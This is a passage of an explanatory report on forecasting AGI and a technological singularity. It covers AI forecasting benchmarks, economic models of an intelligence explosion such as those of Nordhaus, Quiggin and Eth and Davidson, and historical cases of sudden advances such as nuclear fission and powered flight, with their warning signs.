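Forecasts with nearer deadlines can be checked against results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, meaning that the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Telling the Future (2026) reports this in a newsletter. Its author works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people. The author now thinks the AI systems' main advantage is thoroughness. For example, one system read Amharic election results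 to answer a question about Ethiopia. The systems still sometimes misapply probability or put too much weight on their own reasoning.

Forecasting scientific discoveries seems to be harder. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models (GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1) on advances published after each model's training data ended. The questions came from 4,760 advances in eight disciplines. All six models are now well behind the best models.

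When asked which of four methods would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. But when models had to say whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, they were right only 45 to 53 percent of the time, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57 percent. When they had to propose a method themselves, their proposals were often workable but seldom resembled what the scientists had done, and the best model scored 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance. This fits MacIntyre's story of the wheel, because a multiple-choice question already contains the discovery and the model only has to recognise it.

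The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 5 to 36 months on average. Part of this error probably comes from the design of the test, which included only advances that scientists had published by March 2026. If twenty of a hundred equally promising lines of research succeeded early, a sensible forecaster would have given all hundred a similar date, and would look too late on the twenty that made it into the test. The yes-or-no questions were also extremely specific. One asked whether a method would show that a certain type of drug strengthened morphine's pain relief in mice without increasing its effects on the heart and breathing. Failure on such questions doesn't show that the models would do badly on broader ones, such as how fast a whole field will advance.

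### Whether anyone can check odds on a unique event

The main objection to Laplace's rule, simulations and AI forecasters is that AGI, like a singularity, will arrive for the first time only once, so there are no resolved forecasts with which to measure anyone's calibration. Sarma and colleagues make this point in a review that language models mostly drafted under the direction of researchers. There is also no evidence about whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

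Even waiting for the outcome would do little to settle whose odds were better. Suppose one person gives AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036, another gives it 20 percent, and an onlooker thinks each equally likely to be right. The onlooker should become only 53 percent confident in the first forecaster if AGI doesn't arrive by then, and 71 percent confident in the second if it does. With a hundred comparable events, the first forecaster would expect 8 to happen and the second 20, so the count would usually show who was closer.

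The usual reply is to score forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner. Every event is unique in some way, but meteorologists still learn from past weather. A model of AGI also makes predictions about the years before AGI, and events can contradict them, as the speed-up of 2026 contradicted those of the AI Futures Model. Sarma and colleagues accept that short-range records are useful but doubt how far the skill transfers to longer-range questions. They note that superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

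People can also reject some odds without waiting for any outcome. Davidson rejected Laplace's prior, for example, because it implied a 91 percent chance of AGI by 1966. It is also inconsistent to give AGI a higher chance by 2036 than by 2040. Such checks rule out careless odds but still allow a wide range, including both Davidson's 1 percent and his 18 percent.

Another reply is that people have to act anyway. A government that decides not to prepare for AGI acts as if the odds were low, whether or not it states them. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem with military planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They advise using AGI forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, without committing firmly to particular dates.

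This argument supports using odds but doesn't show that the odds are accurate. Whether rough odds are good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion if AGI arrived by 2036. It is worth buying if the chance is above 2 percent, and nearly all of Davidson's range is. If it would prevent a loss of only $10 billion, the chance must exceed 10 percent, and his range falls on both sides of that threshold. Preparing too much also has drawbacks, such as rules that protect large companies from new competitors. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use a sufficiently frightening possibility to justify almost any spending, so they favour measures that would be useful whether AGI comes early or late, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems.

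They also want forecasters to say how the odds would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a bare 20 percent whether a particular action would make any difference. AI systems could answer thousands of such questions cheaply. But governments will adopt only one of the policies, so nobody can ever score the answers about the others.

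## The view that there will be no sharp break

The fourth camp argues that so many predicted dates for the singularity have failed because there will be no sharp break. On this view, AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades and without a moment at which earlier patterns stop applying. Supporters give several separate reasons, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

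### Modis and the S-curve

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. What looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left below a ceiling, as with rabbits breeding in a fenced field:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

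Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the formula gives almost the same values as the exponential Me^(α(t − t₀)). When the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is 15 percent higher than the S-curve, a gap Modis thinks most people would notice.

In practice the difference is harder to notice, because a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the data. Suppose the ceiling is 100, α is 0.1 and the midpoint is year 50. The table compares this S-curve with an exponential that passes through its values at years 0 and 20.

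| Year | S-curve | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 33.6 |
| 60 | 73.1 | 238 |
| 80 | 95.3 | 1,690 |

In the first twenty years the quantity grows sevenfold, and the exponential stays within about 1 percent of it. By year 80 the exponential is about eighteen times too high. Modis gives the real example of the total amount of oil produced in the United States. An exponential fits the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and only later data distinguish the two.

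This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but Modis also claims to know roughly where the ceilings are. He argues that a growing quantity begins to transform society when it reaches between 7 and 13 percent of its ceiling. At that point it can grow at most fourteenfold, which he considers too little for a singularity.

If early data can't distinguish an S-curve from an exponential, they also can't show where growth will level off, and his own forecasts show the difficulty. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise by a factor of eight at most. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and an Apple chip of 2023 had 92 billion, about thirty times as many. He put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72 percent of the population, but more than 90 percent of Americans now use it. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively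 from 2013, but it was somewhat faster over the next decade than over the one before.

Kurzweil accepts that every exponential ends, but says that this one will end after the singularity. One of his defenders, commenting on a review of his book, cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A limit that high would not slow growth this century. Modis replies that a series of S-curves together follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off, but this argument can't be used to predict when.

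Modis's later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tested an exponential and a logistic curve on a list of milestones in the history of the universe. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, and it may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology. Someone else might have chosen different milestones, as with Kurzweil's list, and counted the arrival of deep learning in the 2010s.

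### When one input becomes almost free

Economists have a reason to expect gradual change without knowing how far technology can advance. Even if computing improved without limit, the economy would still need things other than computing. William Nordhaus develops this argument in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another as their relative prices change. Suppose an economy uses equal parts of labour and information capital (such as computers and software), and labour stays fixed while information capital grows a millionfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, output only doubles, because labour becomes the bottleneck. If it is 1, output grows a thousandfold, and if it is 2, output grows about 250,000-fold.

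An elasticity above 1 also creates a feedback loop. Information capital makes up a growing share of all inputs, and the economy uses part of its growing output to produce more information capital. Nordhaus simulated a case in which the elasticity is 1.25, labour is constant and the productivity of information capital improves by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. In this model the growth rate rises without limit, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date. Wages also rise steeply, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

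Nordhaus's 2017 revision of the paper looked for signs of this process in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, as estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
| The capital stock is growing ever faster than output | No |
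| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly |
| Official figures are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

Two of the six tests gave weak evidence of acceleration. Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity is growth of 20 percent a year, which the simulation passes at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and the share of information capital would take more than a century to get there. In the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a reader of the published version counted two positive tests out of seven.

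Nordhaus also found that between 1929 and 2012, consumers tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest. As a result, the most rapidly improving industries make up a smaller share of the economy, which slows overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way around 2015. They are weaker evidence about the next few decades, because they extend slow trends in a straight line, and the theory under test is that such trends speed up. Even in Nordhaus's simulation, an observer in the early decades would have seen little unusual. The elasticity could also change. Nordhaus points out that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Data from an economy in which computers help workers may therefore be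 a poor guide to one in which computers replace them.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his review of Kurzweil's book, which he first published in 2005 as John Q, under the title *Singularity draft review*. He thought the review already contained the analysis that economists now need for AI, and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away.

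Quiggin's argument is about how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If they buy 2.3 times as much each time the price halves (an elasticity of demand of 1.2), their spending rises by about 15 percent with each halving and quadruples after ten. If they buy only 1.74 times as much (an elasticity of 0.8), their spending falls to a quarter of its original level after ten halvings. In the first case, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up towards the pace of Moore's law. In the second, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Steady growth of about 3 percent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

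Quiggin notes in his review that his copy of the book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. But he did not rule out very rapid growth. In telecommunications, he wrote, the rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990, once signals became digital. A similar jump across much of the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

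Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies his argument to the current AI boom. The argument is less sceptical than the title suggests, because it describes two possible futures and a quantity that determines which one occurs. In one, very capable AI agents take over the economy. In the other, AI transforms a few fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves most others largely unaffected, and investors lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" at present, but says that nobody can tell for sure.

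### AI as normal technology

People may take decades to switch from an old technology to a new one that could replace it. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread in this way. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the phrase doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Rapid progress in the first does not guarantee rapid progress in the others. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and trained their workers differently. In medicine and other fields where mistakes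 are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and testing to slow adoption further.

They also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This has held so far, but only narrowly, since AI systems have now roughly matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone builds AI that can do essentially everything people can, but not after that. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon such systems will exist, which can't be predicted from the history of electricity.

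AI should spread more easily in programming than in most fields, because programmers like new tools and do not need new buildings to use them. Even in programming, much of the gain does not reach users. In 2026 the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the work of producing a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing and other tasks. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases come only 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, they would come less than 1.6 times as fast. This supports the idea of bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that they are permanent, because AI may later speed up testing and planning too. Counting releases also misses any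 improvement in what each one contains.

AI researchers expect a long delay between invention and use. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is poor evidence for either date, since its date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in a survey taken only a year before. Even so, the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers did not think such machines would quickly lead to full automation.

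Kurzweil has also acknowledged the problem. FAI's *kurzweilomics revisited* quotes a passage from his 2024 book in which he describes a "productivity puzzle", the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1990s despite advances in information technology.

### Whether research feeds on itself

Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would matter little to an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies, because those companies would be automating their own research. Whether AI then improves faster and faster depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

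In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) put the question in terms of a ratio, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency has grown eightfold (three doublings) while cumulative effort has grown fourfold (two doublings), r is 1.5.

Let A be software efficiency and R the cumulative research effort, both starting at 1, so that A = R^r. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

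dR/dt = cA = cR^r

This is the general growth equation dx/dt = gx^φ again, with r as the exponent, so R reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. When r is below 1, progress never stops, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
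| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 510 years |

The best estimates of r are not precise enough to show whether it is above or below 1. In a follow-up later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ten doublings take about fifteen months if r is 3.6 and thousands of years if it is 0.4. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for several kinds of software fell on both sides of 1. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

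One reason for the uncertainty is that AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. This matters because automation would suddenly multiply the researchers but not the chips. If researchers can't test their ideas without large experiments, chips become the bottleneck, as labour does in Nordhaus's low-elasticity case.

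In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, the two were substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier getting larger as models do, the two were complements, which would prevent one. The data covered only four companies and about a decade, so the result depended on an assumption about how useful small experiments are.

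More recent estimates have mostly been less favourable to an explosion. In September 2026, Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because the number of AI researchers might grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

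Naam's figure seems hard to reconcile with a central estimate of 1.2, but the simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this assumption is far too generous. He found that running more agents in parallel helps them finish many problems sooner but helps much less with solving harder ones. If doubling the number of agents increased useful research by only 15 percent, for example, r would have to be above 5 for progress to accelerate. Naam acknowledges that experimental data on large groups of agents are scarce.

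Physical work could also slow the loop. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026), an engineer whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, points out that a chip takes three months to manufacture and a cargo ship from China takes three weeks, regardless of how intelligent the customer is. This is a strong argument against an explosion that needs new hardware every few weeks, but a weaker one against an explosion in software alone.

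### Capability may break before output does

People who expect a singularity can accept most of the economic evidence, because they can argue that AI's abilities will depart from their trend before economic output does. In an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the author Sebastian Mallaby says the AI frontier is moving extremely fast but companies will need a long time to reorganise around it.

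The reply also weakens Nordhaus's reassurance that people would have time to prepare because he expected an economy approaching a singularity to "flash warning signals". If a few companies built superintelligence while capital's share of income was still near 40 percent, those signals would arrive too late.

Some evidence supports the reply. According to Noahpinion, one of Naam's main arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's study of Anthropic contradicted this two months later. Noahpinion also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem within three years. The comparison is limited because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas researchers may have to train a large model to test an idea about training.

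The reply also lets believers explain away any number of years of ordinary growth, if they say that output will respond later without saying how much later. People who expect no sharp break can avoid being proved wrong in a similar way, because they can call a technology normal even if it is as important as electricity.

Both sides would therefore do better to name results that would change their minds. The most informative results would come from inside AI companies. If AI did nearly all of a company's research and each doubling of software efficiency still took longer than the one before, that would be strong evidence against a software explosion. The claim that computing power is a bottleneck would be much weaker if the doublings kept getting shorter while the company's stock of chips stayed the same. Companies usually keep buying chips, however, so outsiders would need internal data to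 tell how much of any speedup came from the extra chips and how much from AI doing the research.

Some believers have given dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Provided nobody deliberately slows progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, so that outcome would count against his view but not refute it.

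Economic evidence will take longer to arrive. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Faster, Please! criticises as economically absurd, the world economy grows by 50 percent in 2032, even though governments have agreed to delay superintelligence. Growth of even 10 percent a year in a rich country would be very hard to explain as normal diffusion, especially if the share of income going to information capital were rising quickly. But if AI could do almost any job as well as a person and growth stayed near 3 percent for another twenty years, believers in an economic singularity would have to accept that Nordhaus was right about the bottlenecks.

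## Do sudden technological advances give warning beforehand?

The four camps disagree about whether anyone could see a break coming. People who extrapolate growth curves expect the curve to steepen for years beforehand. Followers of Popper expect no warning of a break that depends on a new discovery. People who give odds ask what evidence should have raised those odds beforehand. People who expect no sharp break suspect that past advances seem sudden only to those who weren't following them. The history of technology offers some evidence on each of these views.

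### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) aims to count sudden technological advances. For a measure such as the height of the tallest building, it divides each new advance by the previous yearly rate of improvement, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. The extra 200 equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

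The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, including 39 equal to at least a hundred. Many came from patchy records in which almost any new point would look surprising. The group judged that only ten events clearly broke an established trend by more than a century. The table shows six of them.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress in one step |
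|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
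| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some famous advances do not count as sudden. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was less than ten years ahead of a very short trend, and penicillin did not abruptly speed up the decline in American syphilis deaths.

The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the curve that the researcher extends. Explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful as the best of them. That jump equals several thousand years of progress if the earlier trend is treated as two doublings per thousand years, and about three million years if it is treated as a straight line. The size of British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, towards infinity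 in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also reports that, on many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

The count doesn't show how often technologies jump in general, because AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of advances that might have been sudden and looked for large jumps. About a third of its trends contain a clear jump of a century or more, but that share is more like an upper limit than an estimate of the general rate.

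A discontinuity also measures only how much a jump would surprise someone who had extended that one trend. Other evidence may have made the jump predictable. Grace argues that this was true of the missile of 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have worked out that the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would jump as soon as rockets had the range. People who paid attention had about a year's notice of the superconductor of 1987. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until a surprising new material reached that limit in 1986. A related material passed 90 degrees the next year.

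Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them the change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning of faster progress to come.

### Nuclear energy from 1933 to 1945

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table, and their history is detailed enough to ask who knew what, and when.

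| Date | Step | Who knew | Time until the first bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of a nuclear chain reaction | Szilard and the few people he told | 11 years 10 months |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission | Physicists everywhere, within weeks | 6 years 7 months |
| March 1939 | Teams in New York and Paris find that fission releases neutrons | Readers of physics journals | 6 years 4 months |
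| July 1941 | A British committee reports that a bomb is feasible | A few scientists and officials | 4 years |
| December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago | Members of the secret project | 2 years 7 months |

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about splitting atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, records his warning that hopes of obtaining power this way were "the merest moonshine". Two days later, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) brought the dismissal to readers in New Zealand. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford had stressed that he was referring to present means and knowledge, but the short newspaper item left this out.

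He was right about the method he was discussing. As Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) points out, firing a beam of protons at atoms is a hopelessly inefficient way to extract energy from them. But a forecaster needed to estimate the odds that somebody would find another method, and the report in *Nature* contained a hint of one: it described the neutron, discovered the year before, as a very powerful weapon of research.

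Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls reading about the speech and brooding on it as he walked through London. While crossing a street, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. Like Good with his ultraintelligent machine, he knew what the element would have to do but not what it was. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He couldn't raise the £2,000 he wanted for testing all 92 elements. Beryllium, which had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong, failed, as did indium.

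On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work. That same week, in Berlin, Hahn and Strassmann were finishing the paper that announced the splitting of uranium. Szilard had thought harder about chain reactions than anyone, yet he was at his most pessimistic within days of the discovery that proved him right. A forecaster who tracked expert opinion would have concluded that a bomb was becoming less likely. Before that week, probably nobody had good grounds for putting the chance of a bomb by 1945 above a few percent.

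The odds then changed within weeks, though experts who had the same facts still disagreed. Szilard expected at once that fission would release neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had also thought of it, called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. A cheap experiment settled the first part of the question, whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's team and a French one confirmed the result, and OSTI's *Leo Szilard* gives the yield as about two neutrons for each one absorbed.

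Szilard wanted to keep this secret, but the French team published and the Americans followed. Anyone who could read a physics journal therefore had more than six years' warning that a bomb might be possible, but no warning that one was likely. Even Szilard and Fermi believed that summer that uranium and water would sustain a reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, showed them their mistake.

By July 1941 the British MAUD committee expected the material for a first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943. That was about a year and a half too early, a modest error given that a new industry would have to separate atoms by weight. The essential discoveries had been made, and most of the remaining work was construction. But the public no longer had any warning, because American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Most people learned about atomic bombs from the news of Hiroshima.

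The reactor gave its builders far better warning than any of this. Below the critical size, chain reactions die out, but they get longer as the reactor approaches that size. When each neutron produces 0.99 more on average, one leads to a hundred in total. As the Chicago team stacked layers of graphite and uranium, it counted neutrons and could extrapolate to the layer at which the total would grow without limit. Because the team knew which quantity to measure and what its threshold was, its prediction was correct almost to the layer. Herbert Anderson, a physicist on the team, dates the first self-sustaining reaction to 2 December 1942.

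### Powered flight

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses nuclear energy and flight to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough may think it is decades away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew.

Wright had reason to be gloomy, because the brothers' gliders produced much less lift than the published calculations predicted. They then built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and corrected the calculations. By the autumn of 1902 they had a steerable glider that flew well. They still lacked mainly an engine and propellers, so they had about a year's good warning of powered flight.

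Outsiders not only had no warning of powered flight but were misled about how close it was. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's government-funded machine fell into the Potomac, the *New York Times* guessed that a working one might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. No government was hiding their work, as one later would with the atomic bomb. The newspaper was watching the most prominent project, which wasn't the most advanced. Yudkowsky adds that some eminent people still called flight impossible four years after it had happened.

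Yudkowsky chose these cases because experts got them wrong, and two cases can't show how often that happens. The missile of 1957 is a counterexample. He concedes that people had also said "fifty years" when that was about right, but argues that the remark gives little information about the date because it sounds the same whether or not it is correct.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some scientists hope to detect that a sudden change is approaching without understanding its cause. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Nature* that systems as different as lakes and the climate recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point.

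Suppose a disturbance shrinks as e^(−at), where a is the recovery rate, so recovery typically takes a time 1/a. If a falls from 1 per day to 0.1 per day, recovery takes ten days instead of one. Each day's state then resembles the previous day's more closely (the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90), and disturbances accumulate before they fade, making the variance ten times as large. An observer can look for both changes in ordinary records. Even a column about to buckle gives this kind of sign, since it sways back more slowly after a tap.

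Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that the signs appear only when a system drifts gradually towards the point where its present state becomes unstable. A sudden shock, a large random push or a cause that changes too quickly can tip the system into a different state with no slowing in recovery beforehand. In some models, recovery speeds up. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) stress in *Early warning signals* that recovery can also slow when no sudden shift follows.

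The method can work well where its conditions hold. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers turned up the power in a heated acoustic device until it broke into strong, regular oscillations. The indicators rose beforehand, and they stayed flat in a control run at constant power that never reached the threshold. But the faster the researchers raised the power, the less warning they got. If the same relation held for technology, a singularity at the end of ever faster progress would come with less warning.

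Outside the laboratory, false alarms are the main problem. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied separate records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. Only four of the eighteen records showed the kind of tipping point the theory describes, and most indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance.

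A study of beehives found a similar result. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five hives that collapsed after mites infested them with five treated hives that survived. They scored each indicator by how often it would rank a collapsing hive above a healthy one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In daily temperatures, rising variance scored 0.32 and rising correlation 0.48. A fall in the average temperature did best, at 0.57, or 0.66 with readings every twenty minutes. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the team's simulations suggest that the theory failed in practice because a clear signal takes more than four years of data to emerge, which is longer than a beekeeper can wait.

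Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more transitions but also produces more false alarms. In simulations for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), an indicator set to catch 90 percent of transitions also went off in about half the cases where none was coming. Such an indicator is much better at showing that a transition is unlikely than at showing that one is coming. If the chance of a transition in the next decade is 10 percent, an alarm raises it only to about 17 percent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2 percent.

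Nobody has shown that technology meets the conditions for these signs. Lakes and hives tend to return to a normal state after a disturbance, but a field of research keeps growing, and it isn't clear what slower recovery would mean for it. The Chicago reactor suggests that a more promising approach is to find the quantity that drives the feedback and measure how close it is to its threshold.

### Sornette and Taleb

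The physicist Didier Sornette and the former trader Nassim Taleb disagree about how many extreme events have precursors. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb argues that nothing in past experience pointed to the events that matter most in history, and that they seem explicable only afterwards. He advises preparing to survive surprises instead of trying to predict them. Sornette answered in 2009 that many of the largest extreme events are "dragon-kings", which come from feedback and leave traces as they build up. In a financial bubble, for example, people buy because others are buying, and prices may rise faster than exponentially before the crash.

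They disagree more about how common each kind of event is than about whether both kinds exist. Taleb says that a turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, and Hiroshima was likewise a surprise to the public but not to the physicists at Los Alamos. The nuclear case gives some support to each of them. No trend pointed to the discovery of fission, but the reactor's builders could measure the feedback that made its neutron chains grow.

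An intelligence explosion would also be a feedback process, so Sornette's view gives a reason to look for accelerating progress beforehand. Taleb's view fits better if one missing idea would start the feedback. Hindsight can't settle which view is right, because someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find a precursor.

### Why there may be no agreed alarm

People may not act even on a good warning sign. Yudkowsky's essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, while those seated with two actors who ignored it reported it 10 percent of the time. Only three of eight groups of three real students reacted. If each student in these groups had acted independently at the 75 percent rate, at least one would have reported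 the smoke in about 98 percent of groups.

Yudkowsky says a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be many signs that it is close, but each will be open to dispute, because a machine that masters an impressive task may show only that the task was easier than people thought, as happened with chess. He expects researchers to keep calling AGI distant until they personally see how to build it.

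He also describes a conference panel whose members agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively answered. One said that no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, where the best score was then 50 to 60 percent. Within months a program scored about 70 percent, still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

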